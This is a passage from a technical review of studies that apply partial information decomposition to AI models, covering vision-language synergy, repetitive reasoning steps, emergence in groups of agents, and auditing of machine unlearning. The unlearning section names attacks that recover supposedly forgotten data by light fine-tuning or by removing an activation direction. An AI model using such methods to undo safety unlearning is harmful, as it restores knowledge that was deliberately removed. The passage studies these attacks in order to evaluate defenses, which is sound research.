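| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation of synergy with accuracy | Correlation of synergy with accuracy lost without the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | General visual reasoning | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| POPE | Objects that are not in the picture | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Reefknot | Relations between objects | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| PMC-VQA | Medical images | 0.43 | 0.40 |

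On the last two benchmarks, models relied more on information unique to the text. The Qwen-VL and InternVL models consistently had relatively high synergy, while the Gemma 3 and Cambrian models relied more on the text. On MMBench, for example, synergy was 1.11 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.17 for Gemma3-4B.

In this set-up, the decomposition is close to an ordinary conditional mutual information. To estimate what the image provides by itself, Xiu and colleagues replaced the text with noise. That removes the question and the answer options, so the image can hardly indicate whether the model will choose A or B. They found that redundancy and the image's unique information were consistently small. When both are zero, the PID equations give

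S = I(image; answer | text),

which is the information that the image adds once the model has the text. Every non-negative measure would agree. This makes the result more robust, but also means that a simpler quantity would have revealed nearly the same thing. The correlation with accuracy lost after removing the image is reassuring, though not independent, because the synergy estimate already depends on comparing predictions with and without the image.

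The three sets of predictions, from the image, the text and both together, also come from separate runs of the model. PID assumes that all three follow from a single joint distribution, but predictions from an input that is half noise may not fit that distribution. Xiu and colleagues partly acknowledge this by calling their single-source predictions approximate.

Some of the correlation with accuracy may come from how models format their answers. If a model gives the listed options little probability, the method treats its prediction as an even guess among them, which removes any synergy. An answer also counts as correct only if it begins with the right letter. A model that replies in full sentences can therefore score low on both synergy and accuracy.

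Xiu and colleagues also tracked synergy through the layers of several models using the logit lens, which converts a layer's activations directly into predictions about the next token. Synergy usually appeared in the middle-to-late layers, dipped, and then rose sharply in the last layer. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found that the last layers of the language models they studied were mostly redundant. The findings are compatible because the first study measured how image and text jointly determine an answer, while the second measured how the sizes of two heads' outputs predict their own future values.

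In a reproduction of LLaVA-1.5's two-stage training, synergy stayed low during the first stage, which adjusted only the component that connects the image encoder to the language model. It rose in the second stage, when the language model also learned from instructions about images. This finding helps show when a model learns to combine images and text, but it doesn't identify the units responsible.

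### Repetition in written reasoning

Reasoning models often write long solutions that repeat themselves. Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, use redundancy to find the repetitive steps. One source is the current step, the other is all the earlier steps together, and the target is the final answer. They call a step repetitive when

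R − η × max(U, S) > 0,

where U is the information unique to the current step and η is a constant of at least 1. This difference is the step's repetition index.

Halder and colleagues use a language model to rewrite each problem and solution up to 50 times with different numbers, because a single solution provides only one sample. A small separate model turns each piece of text into an embedding, and a clustering algorithm sorts the embeddings into ten groups per variable. They then compute BROJA's atoms from the cluster frequencies.

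On PRMBench, a dataset in which each step is labeled for redundancy, the index classified 61.9% of steps correctly. Comparing embeddings directly got 51.6% right, and an earlier information-gain score got 48.4%.

Its correlation with solution length looks stronger. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it was 0.95 for a DeepSeek-R1 model, 0.91 for QwQ-32B and 0.73 for GPT-4.1. However, a solution's score is the number of repetitive steps, not the proportion of steps that are repetitive. Longer solutions generally have more steps, so some correlation would be likely even if the index flagged steps at random. The correlations also use averages over groups of solutions of similar length, which smooths out differences between individual solutions.

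Halder and colleagues then selected training solutions with lower or higher scores and used them to fine-tune a smaller model. Lower scores in the training data led to shorter solutions (a correlation of 0.98 between score and length), while accuracy stayed similar. This could be practical, but choosing the shorter solution for each problem might work just as well, and they did not test that.

The basic idea also has a problem, because a calculation never adds information to its inputs. In one of the example problems, James runs x miles a day for five days at 10 miles an hour, and the task is to find how many hours he runs in a week. The answer is x/2, and x is the only number that changes between versions, so any step that mentions x determines the answer. An exact PID would therefore classify all later information as redundant, even when a later step performs a new calculation.

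Yet the estimator assigns the fourth step, where the answer appears, about twice as much unique as redundant information (0.71 against 0.36). This is possible because the embeddings and clusters lose much of the detail. The atoms reflect how easily the answer can be read from the compressed text. That is arguably what a researcher wants to know about repetition, but their values depend on the embedding model and the clustering.

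Sampling error adds to this. Three variables with ten clusters each have 1,000 possible combinations, but most problems have at most 50 samples, so the usual bias towards synergy lowers the index. Even in the running example, which had 1,000 samples, using 20 clusters instead of ten raised the synergy at the fourth step from 0.12 to 0.34, though the current step's unique information remained the largest atom.

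This analysis describes relationships between passages of text and uses nothing from inside the reasoning model. The same method would work on solutions written by students.

### What unlearning leaves behind

Unlearning methods try to make a trained model forget particular data without retraining it from scratch, but they may change only the model's outputs. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) looks for traces of that data in the activations. The sources are the final-layer representations of a passage in the original and unlearned models, and the target is whether the passage belonged to the data to be forgotten.

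Information unique to the original model counts as unlearned knowledge, and redundant information counts as residual knowledge. To estimate redundancy, Goel and colleagues used the Redundant Information Neural Estimator (RINE), which trains a simple classifier on each representation to predict membership and penalises disagreement between the two. The estimate is the entropy of the membership label minus the classifiers' average cross-entropy loss. It is a lower bound on redundancy, so a high value is reason for concern, but the data may not be gone even if the value is low.

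They tested five unlearning methods on three models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters. One of the datasets, TOFU, describes 200 fictitious authors. The results for Llama on TOFU were:

| Method | Unlearned knowledge (bits) | Residual knowledge (bits) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
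| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |

A control model retrained without the data had only 0.002 bits of residual knowledge, which suggests that the classifiers were not just recognising the subject matter of the forgotten passages.

The sums in the last column should all be equal, but they range from 0.63 to 0.89 bits. By the PID equations, unlearned plus residual knowledge equals the information that the original model carries about membership, and the original model is the same in every row. The sums for the other two models vary similarly. The ranking of the methods may still be right, but the individual values are less precise than they look.

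Redundancy can also be high when the original memory is gone. Suppose the original model reveals membership perfectly, and an unlearning method erases the memory but scrambles the activations on exactly the forgotten passages. The unlearned model then also reveals membership perfectly, because the scrambling marks those passages. Both models determine the same binary label, so the redundancy equals the label's full entropy.

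The best evidence that the measure is useful comes from attacks that try to recover the forgotten data. Residual knowledge correlated at 0.60 to 0.71 with the success of an attack that fine-tunes the model on a few harmless examples, and at 0.45 to 0.56 with the success of an attack that removes a direction from the model's activations. A standard test for whether a passage was in the training data correlated less strongly in every comparison, at 0.24 to 0.51.

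Goel and colleagues also made the Llama model unlearned with RMU decline to answer when both classifiers confidently classified a passage as forgotten. This raised a standard forgetting score from 0.72 to 0.83 and lowered general performance from 0.51 to 0.49. Having the model decline whenever it was uncertain raised the forgetting score only to 0.77.

### Synergy as a criterion for emergence

Riedl and Rosas propose using information decomposition to judge claims that an AI system is more than the sum of its parts. On their account, a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task. They intend the criterion to cover attention heads, groups of AI agents, and people working with AI.

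The experiments with ten number-guessing agents used the agents' guesses as sources and MMI and I_min as redundancy measures. They randomly varied the instructions: some agents were given personas, and others were also told to think about what the rest might do. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but their interaction did (β = 0.24, p = 0.014). This suggests that groups need both a shared goal and different roles.

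Riedl and Rosas apply the decomposition to people working with AI, mostly arguing from bounds instead of estimating the atoms. The sources are the person and the AI, and the target is the outcome of their joint work. On questions that the AI could not answer alone, they take the AI's own information about the outcome to be close to zero, which rules out both redundancy and information unique to the AI. People still did better on these questions with the AI than without it. Riedl and Rosas also rule out the person's own unique information, partly because ability alone and ability with the AI were statistically distinct, and attribute the improvement to synergy. Synergy here includes cases where the AI merely prompts people to remember something they already knew.

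A precise criterion is better than an informal appeal to emergence, but this one is so weak that an AND gate meets it. One of the proposed tests is whether pairs of agents have positive synergy about their joint future. When synergy is computed with MMI, it can be positive even for agents that never interact, because each agent's own state persists over time. The agent experiments controlled for this persistence, which is essential when the test uses MMI.

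Riedl and Rosas know that MMI can assign redundancy to unrelated sources. Their guidelines recommend adding a second measure from a different family, using more than one time interval, and checking a known case of purely unique information, where MMI and BROJA give different results. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues do not fully meet these guidelines because they report only one measure and one time interval. Riedl and Rosas still cite the study's silencing experiments as causal evidence and its fine-tuning as evidence of control. The silencing experiments are causal evidence that the heads matter, but they do not show that the heads matter because of their synergy.

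Some networks memorise their training data and only much later begin to generalise. Riedl and Rosas predict that the O-information of the hidden activations will switch from positive to negative when generalisation begins, which can be tested without labels. They concede that simpler measures are often enough in practice, and that PID's main value is to make clear what those measures capture.

### No measurements of single neurons

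The four empirical studies differ in nearly every choice that a decomposition requires:

| Study | Unit | Target | Human labels used? | Redundancy measure | Test by intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | Attention head or expert | Sizes of both units' outputs at the next token | No | I_min or MMI (accounts differ) | Silenced units, added noise, trained selected heads |
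| Xiu and colleagues | Averaged image or text embedding | Model's own answer | Only to score accuracy | BROJA | Removed the image |
| Halder and colleagues | Text of the current or earlier steps | Final answer | Only to calibrate and test the index | BROJA | Added errors to steps, selected training data |
| Goel and colleagues | Final-layer representation before or after unlearning | Membership in the data to forget | Yes, from the dataset | RINE | Attacked the unlearned models |

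None of these studies measures the selectivity or feature mixing of a single neuron. The smallest units they examine are attention heads and experts, which are ranked by how they vary together, not by which inputs they respond to. A head could therefore rank as synergistic whether it handled one feature or many. Direct studies of neurons in language models rely on descriptions and interventions instead.

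Goel and colleagues suggest applying their audit to individual layers or heads. Its two sources could also be one neuron's activation before and after unlearning, which would show whether that neuron still distinguishes the forgotten passages. This would measure a single neuron's selectivity, but the target would still be a label.
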